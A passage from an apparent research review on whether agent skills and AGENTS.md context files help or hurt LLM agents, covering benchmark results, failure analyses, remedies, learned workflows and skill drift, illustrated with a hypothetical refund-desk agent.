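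### A second test with two agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of delivering the information. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted real tasks from three Python repositories. They attempted each task three times with no instruction file, three times with an AGENTS.md file that was always in the context, and three times with wiki pages that they could open when needed, much like a skill.

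| Condition | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in the context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant. For two repositories, the wiki was 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md file, so the third condition also changed the content, but the extra material didn't help. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Its results agree with those of Gloaguen and colleagues but add little statistical evidence.

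Its main contribution is its analysis of failures. Khatri examined runs that had failed only one to four tests, where one more piece of information might have made the difference. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew the relevant rule from reading the code but applied it wrongly. The agents had the facts they needed but made programming mistakes, which a general description of the repository can't prevent.

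One line in a repository's AGENTS.md file did seem to change how an agent worked. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning and 2.4 times with the warning always in its context, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. These results come from a handful of tasks and weren't significant, and Codex showed no such saving. The warning is still a good example of what to put in a standing file, since an agent can otherwise learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

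### Why skills helped and overviews didn't

The two lines of evidence are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The best skills in SkillsBench supplied specialised procedures that the models lacked and could rarely work out from the files they had, such as how to find and compare regulatory filings. The typical AGENTS.md file mostly describes code that the agent can already read, in a programming language that its training covered well. The same contrast appears within the studies. SkillsBench found nearly its smallest gains in software engineering, the Viper skill worked because agents often didn't think of using the library, and model-written files became useful only when their content was no longer available elsewhere.

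Part of the gap comes from the research methods. SkillsBench paired each task with skills chosen for it and dropped tasks where the skills made no difference, while an AGENTS.md file has to serve every task in its repository. The studies also used different models, and none has tested skills and instruction files on the same tasks. The contrast between 16.6 points and roughly zero therefore exaggerates the difference between the two formats. A skill that only described a repository's folders would probably help as little as an overview in AGENTS.md.

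For the refund desk, this suggests leaving out what the agent can learn from one find_order call, such as which fields an order contains, and keeping what it can't guess, such as the $200 limit.

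## How relevant guidance causes failures

Relevant, accurate guidance can still make an agent fail. The agent may abandon a strategy that was working, copy an example's defaults, do far more work than the task needs, or act on a later step too soon. In SkillsBench, success fell with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the runs were too few to show whether the skills caused the losses. Researchers have since compared individual runs and read what the agents did to find out how the harm happens.

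### How a study can blame the guidance

An agent that fails with a skill might have failed without it too. A convincing case against the skill needs three kinds of evidence:

1. Paired runs. The researchers run the same model in the same harness on the same task and change only the guidance.
2. Repeated trials. A single pair of runs can differ by chance alone.
3. Trajectories, which are the step-by-step records of the runs. The researchers find the first point where two runs differ and check whether something in the guidance explains the difference.

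*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports that skills written by a model gave no reliable gain over the task prompt alone in 7,560 runs. In 1,512 further runs, the full skills did about as well as irrelevant text of the same length.

Paired runs with a whole library can't show which skill did the damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, therefore hid skills at random. In each of 12 rounds on 15 practice tasks, every skill had a 40% chance of appearing in the agent's instructions. The score of skill j on task i is

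C(j, i) = (success rate on i with j) − (success rate on i without j)

*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), which reviews such methods, cites the finding that for GPT-5.1, over 90% of 103 skills had scores that differed by more than 0.40 between tasks. Chance could produce much of this variation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the same skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Each score compares about five runs with about seven others, so its standard error can reach 0.29. Even if the errors were half that size and a skill had the same effect on every task, the highest and lowest of 15 scores would typically differ by about 0.5.

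### Displacing a strategy that worked

Tank and Nama tested 486 office tasks under four conditions with three pairs of model and harness (MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code), for a total of 5,832 runs. The tasks were 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 edits to Excel workbooks. For each pair, an LLM listed the recurring errors of the unaided agent, and three skill-writing tools each turned the same list into a library.

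Every library broke some tasks, meaning that the agent failed them with the library after solving them without it. The number ranged from 2 to 41. Tank and Nama conclude that the best libraries came out ahead mainly because they broke fewer tasks. The Treasury questions fit that conclusion. MiniMax's best library gained 15 tasks and broke 6, while one of the others gained 14 and broke 13, and the other gained 16 and broke 12. The spreadsheets fit it less well, because Sonnet's best library gained the most tasks (66) but broke 19, while one of the others broke 16. After correction for 18 comparisons, only Sonnet's three improvements on spreadsheets remained significant.

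One of the researchers then read the records of all 81 Treasury regressions and sorted them by cause.

| Kind of regression | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding displacement | The agent opened a skill, then used the wrong input, such as the wrong table, year or definition | 59 |
| Osmosis | The agent opened no skill, but the descriptions in its context seem to have changed its answer | 14 |
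| Grounding and verification displacement | The agent used a wrong input and also failed to check its answer | 3 |
| Other | There was no sign of influence, or no readable record | 5 |

Relevant guidance can interfere with grounding, which means finding and reading the actual data for the task. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the MiniMax agent read 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With skills for navigating the documents, it read 949 for 1934 and answered 542. It subtracted correctly both times, so the error came from the reading. The skills' general search procedure had replaced a better reading of the documents.

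Osmosis, in which skill descriptions affect an agent that opens no skill, is harder to establish. Sonnet correctly gave a customs-duty average as 37.708% without skills, and answered 38.757% with each of the three libraries, even though it opened no skill in any run. Some descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama think these pushed the agent towards a different set of figures. They treat the agreement between the three libraries as evidence against chance. But they ran the unaided agent only once per task, and a task counts as a regression only if that run passed. If Sonnet usually answers 38.757% without skills and got lucky in that one run, the results would be the same.

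The skill descriptions may also help by themselves. MiniMax opened a skill on only 5–14% of the spreadsheet tasks, and 84–93% of its gains came on tasks where it had opened none. Some of these gains must also be due to chance. Tank and Nama recommend comparing an agent with no library, one with only the descriptions, and one that can also open the skills. This would settle the question, but they haven't done it.

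### Instructions for the middle of the task

Tank and Nama argue that skills mostly describe the procedure, while the remaining errors occur before it, in grounding, and after it, in verification (checking the result). The evidence on grounding is fairly good. Depending on the model, there were 13 to 24 Treasury questions that the agent got wrong both without skills and with every library. It nearly always returned a number, but often for the wrong quantity. For one question with the answer 261, the agent averaged three monthly totals and answered about 67,200 in every condition, an error that a better averaging procedure wouldn't have fixed.

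The evidence on verification comes from 663 failed spreadsheet runs with a formula in the graded cells. Tank and Nama recalculated the formulas in a full spreadsheet program and found that 396 gave a wrong value, which the agent might have noticed by looking at the result. Another 226 were correct but had failed because the original grader couldn't evaluate functions such as AGGREGATE. Tank and Nama count these as a sign of missing verification too, though these cases seem to show a faulty grader rather than a gap in the skills. The published corrections cover only the runs with skills, so the corrected number of regressions is unknown.

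### Copying an example's defaults

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* examines failures by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. To get more comparisons, the researchers added up to five similar public skills for each original one. They counted a failure when a run with one skill failed but another run of the same task passed, either without a skill or with a different one. After discarding duplicates and unclear cases, they assigned a cause to each of 125 failures.

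| What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Filled in a required element wrongly | 46 |
| Left out a required element | 36 |
| Put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| Ended up with a different software setup from the grader's | 13 |
| Used up its budget on the procedure | 4 |
| Applied a skill that didn't fit the task | 2 |

Skills on the wrong topic caused almost none of these failures. The study's design made that likely, because the researchers added only skills whose descriptions closely matched the originals, and agents could decline to load them. Irrelevant skills returned by a search are a separate problem. In many of the failures in the table, the skill was on the right topic, but the agent treated its defaults, examples or templates as requirements of the task.

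One of the 46 wrongly filled elements comes from a spreadsheet task that asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With one skill, the agent entered

(Exports − Imports) / GDP

and the grader found the values about 100 times too small. In the reference run, the agent multiplied the same ratio by 100. If exports are 300, imports 400 and GDP 2,000, the first formula gives −0.05 and the second −5. Storing the ratio and letting the cell display it as a percentage is common practice, so the first formula is a reasonable default, but it wasn't what this task required. The paper prints both formulas without the passage in the skill that led to the choice, so readers can't check that link themselves.

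The link between guidance and failure is clearer in a case where the agent left out a requirement. The task required a program with adjustable chunk size, overlap, number of results and model settings. The skill's example showed only the first three. The agent made those three adjustable and left out the model settings.

The word "harmful" is too strong for many of these cases. Only 38 of the 125 failures come from comparing a run with a skill to a run without one. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another, so it might also have failed with no skill. Wrong, missing or unfinished elements account for 69 of those 87 failures (79%) but only 17 of the 38 (45%). Files in the wrong place and mismatched software therefore matter more among the failures a skill causes than the overall table suggests. In one such case, an agent judged the project's copy of a spreadsheet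 library to be outdated, installed a newer one and tested its work against that, but the grader used the project's copy.

### A copied default at the refund desk

Suppose the shop adds a worked example to its refund skill, in which a customer returns a $60 kettle:

```
find_order("A-1175")  ->  price 60
issue_refund("A-1175", 60)
```

The owner of the $240 coffee machine now wants to keep it and get half the price back because of a scratch. An agent without the example would probably take the amount from the request and refund $120, which needs no approval. An agent that copies the example takes the amount from find_order, asks the manager to approve $240, and refunds $240 when the manager agrees.

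This run obeys all three of the shop's rules, so a program that checks only those rules would accept it. To find out whether the example causes the error, the shop could run the same request ten times each without the skill, with the full skill, and with the skill but without the example. If the $240 refunds appear only when the example is present, the shop should change the example. It could add a second one with a partial refund, and describe the amount as "what this customer is owed, which may be less than the price".

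### Doing more work than the task needs

A skill can also make a successful run use far more tokens or time. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* reports 182 pairs of runs in which both passed, but the run with the skill under study used more tokens and more time than the reference run, and more than twice as much of at least one. In 128 of the pairs, the reference run had no skill.

Extra steps were the main cause of waste in 114 cases. In 67 of these, the agent repeated tests, rebuilds or checklist items after it had produced the result. In 30, it built the result in a needlessly elaborate way, and in 17 it explored too much before starting. Longer context was the main cause in only 46 cases, nearly always because of the skill's main text rather than its optional reference files. In the remaining 22 cases, the main cause was having to install or repair software that the skill had led the agent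 to use. Shortening a skill would therefore fix only some of the waste, and the skill's author also has to decide which steps are worth doing every time.

### Fewer setup failures, but little more checking

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors skills remove. For each task, a model condensed five earlier attempts into a skill. Cleaned-up records of the same attempts served as a second form of guidance. An LLM then compared three new runs of the task (with no guidance, with the records and with the skill) and gave each run one of 12 labels. This produced 528 sets of three runs. The table shows the share of runs that received each of six of these labels.

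| Label | No guidance | Records | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software setup or infrastructure failed | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Output had the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Algorithm or logic was wrong | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Agent checked its work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Agent ran out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Agent misapplied or ignored the skill | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

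Skills nearly eliminated setup failures, which makes sense because a setup sequence that worked once will usually work again. But the agents still often judged their work by reading it rather than running it, even though the skill template included a section on verifying the result. A longer checklist isn't an obvious solution, because extra cost often came from repeated verification. Tank and Nama recommend checks that the agent can execute, and running one such check on the final result seems a sensible compromise.

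Skills also introduced a new failure, in which the agent ignored the skill or applied it mechanically when a condition no longer held. This happened in 10% of the runs. Overall success was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without guidance, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was this small even though the test favoured skills, since each one came from earlier attempts at the same task.

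The labels are rough, since the LLM labeled 10.4% of the runs without guidance as successes guided by a skill. Each task appears six times with different skills, made from different mixes of successful and failed attempts, but the run without guidance seems to be the same one each time. The 28 labels behind the 5.3% therefore probably come from about five runs.

### Acting on later steps too soon

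A procedure gives the order of the steps but doesn't show which are already complete. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised a 14-step wound-care procedure with a voice assistant that a researcher operated. The patients asked 171 questions, which the researchers later put to seven LLMs, first with only the conversation, then with the whole procedure, and finally with a four-page care handout as well.

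The extra information reduced the average share of faulty answers from 68% to 63% and then to 55%. But with the whole procedure, six of the seven models more often introduced a later step before the patient had finished the current one. Across 1,197 pairs of answers, 35 newly moved ahead and 7 stopped doing so. For example, one patient at the hand-washing step asked, "Do I do it?" Without the procedure, GPT-4o told the patient to wash their hands, but with it, GPT-4o also mentioned the next step, placing the bag of supplies on the counter.

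These models are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, two Gemini 1.5 models and two Claude 3.5 models), and they answered questions rather than acting as agents. In a second test, Bali and colleagues told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, not to assume anything they couldn't observe and not to move on early. On average, 47.5% of the answers were still faulty. However, the researchers don't report whether the procedure still made the newer models move on early, and their printed example of this error comes from GPT-4o mini.

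In a related result, the newer model GPT-5.4 succeeded less often on retail tasks when its instructions included PolicyGuide's procedure graph. Kang and colleagues didn't trace the cause, so it may be a different one.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to hide skills that seem likely to hurt performance. For each new task, Wang and colleagues find the most similar practice tasks, average each skill's scores on them to predict its effect, and remove skills with negative predictions. They had noticed that in τ-bench's retail tasks, rules learned from complicated exchanges disrupted simple cancellations. Their method raised GPT-4.1's success rate on the retail tasks by 8.7% in relative terms.

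On the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps, GPT-5.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time without skills, 49.9% with an earlier skill-learning method and 66.4% with a newer method that hides skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 70.3% to 75.3%. The newer method also reorganises the skill library and adds five handwritten templates, so hiding skills doesn't explain the whole gain, but it accounted for most of it in the researchers' ablations.

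A second remedy is to rewrite the skills for the task before the run. *SkillAligner* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the task, five retrieved skills and a description of the available tools, then write a short guide with a main route, checks, things to avoid and fallbacks. The agent sees only this guide. In one shopping task with a $50 limit, an agent with the original skills chose the closest match to the search and went over budget. The rewritten guide required the agent to stay within the limit.

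The table shows the share of all tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved without skills but failed with them.

| Tasks | Original skills | Rewritten guide |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| WebShop | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Questions answered by search | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Across three models and these three sets of tasks, average success was 40.9% without skills, 47.1% with the original skills and 58.2% with the guide. A guide written without any skills reached only 46.0%, so most of the gain came from the skills' content. The model writes the guide once, before the first action, so the guide doesn't account for anything the agent discovers later.

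A third remedy is to test each change to a skill before accepting it. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, try every proposed edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half passed. With F as the number of failed tasks that now pass and R as the number of passed tasks that now fail, they accept an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0  and  R ≤ R₀

F₀ and R₀ are the same counts from a new run with the unedited library. They account for some flips that the edit didn't cause. On a benchmark of medical-record tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the test, agents with written skills did no better than agents with none. The gains were much smaller on a second medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored 70.5% without skills and 70.3% with them.

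Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a skill is harmless on new tasks. *SkillGen* (2026) describes a similar check that greatly reduced harm, but one skill that passed it fixed 51 ALFWorld tasks and broke 57 for Llama 3.1 8B, a difference that could be chance. In a chemistry test, another model's success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%, with 3 tasks fixed and 10 broken.

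## Writing, learning and updating the knowledge

A skill's author can be a person who knows the work, a model writing from its general knowledge, or a model extracting lessons from records of past runs. These authors know different things. At the refund desk, the manager knows the $200 limit, a model writing from general knowledge would have to guess it, and a model using past runs would learn it only if an agent had encountered it.

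Knowledge written by people takes the most labour, and it can still be wrong for the agent. For example, the expert's graph lowered success on one of the Procedural Graphs benchmarks. These problems have led to interest in having models write the knowledge.

### Expert-written and generated skills in AFTER

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduced AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six roles in technology companies, such as data scientist and project manager. Each of its 22 skills has a handcrafted version, which the researchers adapted from public skills, and a generated version, which a leading LLM drafted as a broad reference. Thirteen models attempted the tasks in a single call, without tools, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

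| Model | Tasks | No skill | Handcrafted | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Generative AI engineer | 15.3% | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Generative AI engineer | 40.0% | 43.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Data scientist | 20.5% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Data scientist | 42.0% | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Average of 13 models | All six roles | 34.1% | 34.1% | 36.8% |

The handcrafted skills made no difference on average, and the generated ones added 2.7 points. Generated skills beat handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models.

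Belikova and colleagues conclude that skills help weaker models more consistently. Their example is the generative AI role, where the small Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points from a generated skill and GPT-5.4 gained 3.1 from a handcrafted one, taking the better version for each model. On the data science tasks, GPT-5.4 gained more, with 13.0 points compared with 4.0 for Gemma. Across all roles, the better version added 4.6 points for Gemma and 2.5 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.4 for the small GPT-OSS-20B. The pattern holds for some pairs of models but is too inconsistent to predict how much a given model will gain.

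### Why generated skills did worse in SkillsBench

In SkillsBench, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success. Several differences could explain the contrast with AFTER:

- **Time of writing.** The SkillsBench agents wrote their skills just before the task and often didn't open them. AFTER's skills existed in advance, and the harness put them in the prompt.
- **Tools.** A model that can't run a query or look up a command gets more from a general reference than an agent that can do both.
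- **Tasks.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted 288 of AFTER's 382 tasks, so another model's general reference may cover much of what they require.

The handcrafted skills in AFTER were also easier to beat. SkillsBench pairs each task with skills chosen for it, whereas AFTER's handcrafted SQL skill covers only how to turn an unfamiliar database into structured text. The generated SQL skill covers joins, optimisation and several programming libraries, so the comparison reflects the skills' breadth as much as whether a human or a model wrote them.

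Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but putting a generated skill in the prompt isn't enough by itself to produce a reliable gain. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* also put the skills in the prompt of a single call and found no reliable gain. It attributes this to redundant advice where models already did well, conflicting advice where they did moderately well, and weak statistical reasoning where they did badly.

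### Extracting workflows from past runs

An agent's own runs contain details that a model's general knowledge lacks. An early system for using them was Agent Workflow Memory, which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, tested on websites. It works in five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness records the request, each observation and each action.
2. An LLM judges whether the run succeeded. The system keeps only the successes.
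3. An LLM extracts routines that could recur and replaces particular values with placeholders. "Dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
4. The system stores each routine with a description of its purpose. Every step records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action.
5. The harness adds the stored workflows to the agent's context for later tasks on the same website.

KnowAgent also filtered an agent's own runs but used them to train the model, whereas here they remain text that a person can read and edit.

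The third step is difficult because the record of one run doesn't show which numbers to generalize. A workflow drawn from the coffee machine case should replace the $240 price with a placeholder but keep the $200 limit. The second step carries the same risk as KnowAgent's self-training, since a judge that looks only at the outcome may keep a run that skipped the manager.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, GPT-4 succeeded on 35.5% of tasks with the workflow memory and 15.0% in a similar agent without it. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts scored 33.0%, but it was a separate system, so the small lead is weak evidence about whose workflows are better. Most of the learning happened in the first 40 or so tasks.

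Many WebArena tasks share a template, which makes reuse easy. On a subset with one task per template, the agent with memory still scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% without it. On the full benchmark, a simple rule that removed duplicate and invalid action sequences did as well as the LLM's extraction (35.6%), so the gain there didn't depend on careful abstraction.

A model that reads a workflow still chooses every action itself. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) instead turns successful runs into a graph that a program executes, calling a model only at the steps that need one. Fixed sequences often can't adapt to what happens as they run. When Wang and colleagues let their agent call whole workflows as single actions, a flight-booking workflow typed in "New York" but couldn't respond when the site offered a choice of airports.

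### Successes, failures and the model that reads them

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory learns nothing from failures. Huang, Xu and colleagues tested what failed runs add in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026). A model attempted half the tasks in a domain, an "extractor" model condensed all the runs into one skill, and the first model used that skill on the other half. They repeated this with six models, five extractors and five domains.

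Success rose in 75% of the 150 combinations and fell in 25%. In ALFWorld, it fell in 47% of combinations. Many of the changes were only a point or two, so some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. The strongest model didn't write the most helpful skills. On spreadsheet tasks, skills written by the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added 5.9 points on average, while those written by GPT-5.4 added 1.7.

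The researchers then varied the proportion of successful runs among those the extractor read. Skills extracted from failures alone performed worst in all three domains tested. But in ALFWorld, a pool of mostly failures and a few successes worked best, probably because failed runs show which actions the environment rejects. Discarding all failures, as Agent Workflow Memory does, therefore loses useful information in some domains.

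Jiang and colleagues found that skills did 6.06 points better than workflow memory in a direct comparison. The skill made the agent's procedure more stable in 65.7% of their skill cases, and it supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%.

### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

A refund conversation might include a warranty question and a change of address. A skill based on the whole conversation is useful for few later customers, but a skill for finding an order is useful for most. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested in *Break It Down, Pass It On* whether skills for such smaller tasks transfer better than skills based on whole conversations.

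One agent worked on each task as a whole and wrote one skill from the full run, while another divided the task into subtasks and wrote one skill from each. Both stored skills as text or code and retrieved the five most similar ones for later work. Eleven models attempted tasks with simulated apps, office documents and data analysis. The table shows average success.

| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
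|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills from whole tasks lowered success, while skills from subtasks raised it slightly. But only the subtask agent had a planner and kept summaries, so Feng and colleagues checked that the skills mattered by giving the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. It did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks.

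Skills written as text beat skills written as code on average, but the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with code on the app tasks. Its subtask agent scored 68.3% without skills, 72.4% with text and 77.5% with code. On data analysis, both formats slightly lowered its score.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict which skills transfer. Their utility score multiplies two quantities:

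specificity(s) = Pr[maxⱼ cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ)]

abstractness(s) = exp H(softmax(c / 0.1)) / N

Here cⱼ is the similarity between skill s and task j, tᵢ and tₖ are two random tasks, N is the number of tasks, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the similarity is spread. A skill scores high on specificity if it closely matches at least one task, and high on abstractness if it is relevant to many. A skill for one customer's unusual request scores low on abstractness, and "be careful with money" would probably score low on specificity.

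The subtask agent succeeded on 22.8% of tasks when it retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and on 31.0% when it retrieved the highest-scoring ones. In another test, agents did better with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower half. But the score depends only on similarity, so a refund skill with the wrong limit would score about the same as one with the right limit. The score can help find skills that won't be reused, but it can't identify false ones.

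### Narrow and varied experience

In AFTER, Belikova and colleagues studied how much experience a skill needs. They had five systems revise handcrafted skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations, using runs from either one training task or five, and measured the change in the average share of tests passed on new tasks.

With one training task, performance on new tasks changed by between −2.7 and +2.5 points. With five, two systems gained 18.0 and 8.3 points, but the other three changed by between −3.9 and +2.0. One system improved by 14.9 points on its single training task and lost 2.7 on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. Varied experience seems to help, but five tasks also provide more material than one, so the experiment can't show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

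Skills also became specialised by role. A PDF skill learned from project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one learned from data scientists' tasks raised scores on those by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries, while data scientists wanted to extract data. A company may therefore do better with two PDF skills than with one that every department edits.

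### What useful skills have in common

Reading a skill is a poor way to judge it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and domain and asked which was better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and only 15.8% of the time when the skills differed by at least five points.

They then identified three features of the more successful skills: an explanation of how a failure happens, specific actions to take, and a list of risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 was right 73.8% of the time, though the researchers seem to have derived the criteria from the same pairs. Adding the criteria to the extractor's instructions was a better test, and it improved success in all nine combinations, by 1.55 points on average. A general list of virtues such as clarity and completeness lowered success by 0.59 points.

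Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, looked for useful features in published skills. They ran each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks three times with and without its skills, on every combination of three models and three harnesses. The skills raised average success in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. Here the stronger model gained more, with GPT-5.5 improving by 3.5 to 8.4 points more than Qwen3.5-27B in each harness. A weaker model has more to learn from a skill but may also be less able to carry it out.

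The exam-scheduling task, on which success had also fallen in SkillsBench, illustrates this. Its skills favour integer programming, a demanding mathematical method, although simpler methods would work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex harness passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one run, GPT-5.5 also had trouble with integer programming but switched to a simpler method and passed.

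For each of 23 tasks that come with a single skill, the researchers collected the five most relevant alternatives from 37,596 published skills and tested them. They started with ten comparisons in which one skill passed every run and another failed every run. An LLM proposed explanations from the skills and run records, and two of the researchers checked these against the evidence and further cases. This produced 17 authoring practices in five stages, condensed here with examples for the refund desk.

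| Stage | What the skill should contain | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Cases it does and doesn't cover, tools and permissions it needs, when to read each reference | "For full and partial refunds, not exchanges." |
| Adaptation | How to choose a method, what the data mean, which example values to replace | "The $60 is an example. Use the amount this customer is owed." |
| Implementation | Every script it mentions, how to call it, what each step passes on, what alternative methods must still achieve | "Pass the order number from find_order to issue_refund." |
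| Verification | How to check the final result, and which changes require a new check | "If the amount changes after approval, ask again." |
| Correction | How to diagnose a failure, when to stop retrying, which requirements to keep | "After two failed payments, call an employee. Never split a refund to avoid the limit." |

These practices are associated with good skills, but they haven't been tested as causes. Good skills may share other qualities, and Cheng and colleagues call for controlled experiments on each practice. They also tested a way of choosing skills, in which an LLM lists the operations a task needs and scores how well each skill supports them. The skill this method ranked first beat the most relevant skill by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. That is only three or four more successes in 69 runs, on the same tasks that had inspired the method.

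They also tested how to combine skills on the 41 tasks with at least three skills. Telling the agent which intermediate result each skill should pass to the next raised success by 6.5 to 11.4 points, compared with supplying the same skills without a plan.

### Updating skills from everyday use

Skills can be improved after their release. In *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents that serve different users send their run records to a central system. The system groups the records by skill, which brings together each skill's successes and failures under different conditions. An LLM then revises the skill, writes a new one or changes nothing. It leaves the steps that worked in successful runs unchanged and edits only what seems to have caused the failures.

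At night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. Users receive the new version only if it did better. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills can't get worse over time, but chance can make a worse version win a small comparison, and a skill can become wrong without any edit.

### When a tool changes under a skill

Suppose the refund skill includes the line "Call issue_refund with amount_usd set to the amount owed." The payment provider then replaces the argument amount_usd with amount_cents. If the tool checks its arguments strictly, the old call fails. The agent may then read the new definition and send 24000 for the coffee machine, but it will still waste a call in every conversation until someone fixes the skill.

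A change in an argument's meaning is worse, because the old call still goes through. If the provider switches an argument called "amount" from dollars to cents, a call meant to pay $240 pays $2.40.

Researchers call such changes drift. The simplest way to look for it is to check every version number, web address and setting that a skill mentions. This produces many false alarms, because some of these details don't matter. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built SkillGuard to check only the assumptions that a skill depends on, which they call contracts:

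1. A program finds mentions of outside things, such as packages, addresses and settings. An LLM adds assumptions that simple patterns miss, such as the expected format of a result.
2. The LLM labels each one "operational" if the skill needs it to work, or "incidental" if it doesn't. The amount_usd argument is operational. A comment that someone tested the skill with version 3.1 of a payment library is incidental.
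3. A program compares the operational assumptions with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
4. If an assumption no longer holds, a model receives the skill, the assumption, its place in the text and any known old and new values, and repairs that part.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, including 250 in which a value had changed without affecting the skill. Plain checks without contracts had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard's caution also makes it miss drift. It found 76% of the known changes with the best of five models and between 24% and 62% with the others. In a check of 49 real skills against live sources, it flagged 14. By labels fixed in advance, 22 of the 49 had drifted, and SkillGuard had flagged 12 of them. The researchers later decided that the other two flagged skills had drifted as well.

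Telling the model which assumption had failed also helped it repair the skill. It succeeded in one round 78% of the time, compared with 10% when it knew only that the skill was out of date. The 10% is a weak baseline, since a model can hardly guess the new name of an argument. A plain description of the change raised success to 60%, and the difference between 60% and 78% was not statistically significant. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one didn't, so the test didn't show whether the repaired skill worked.

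SkillGuard is less reliable on changes like the one in the refund example. With the best model, it caught all changed addresses and version numbers but only 60–67% of configuration, deprecation and schema changes. Its live checks also rely largely on public sources, which wouldn't cover a shop's private tools. Whenever the tool definitions on its MCP server change, the shop could compare them with the argument names in its skills, which would catch the switch to amount_cents. If the argument kept its name but changed from dollars to cents, the shop would need to run a refund on a test order and check how much money arrived.
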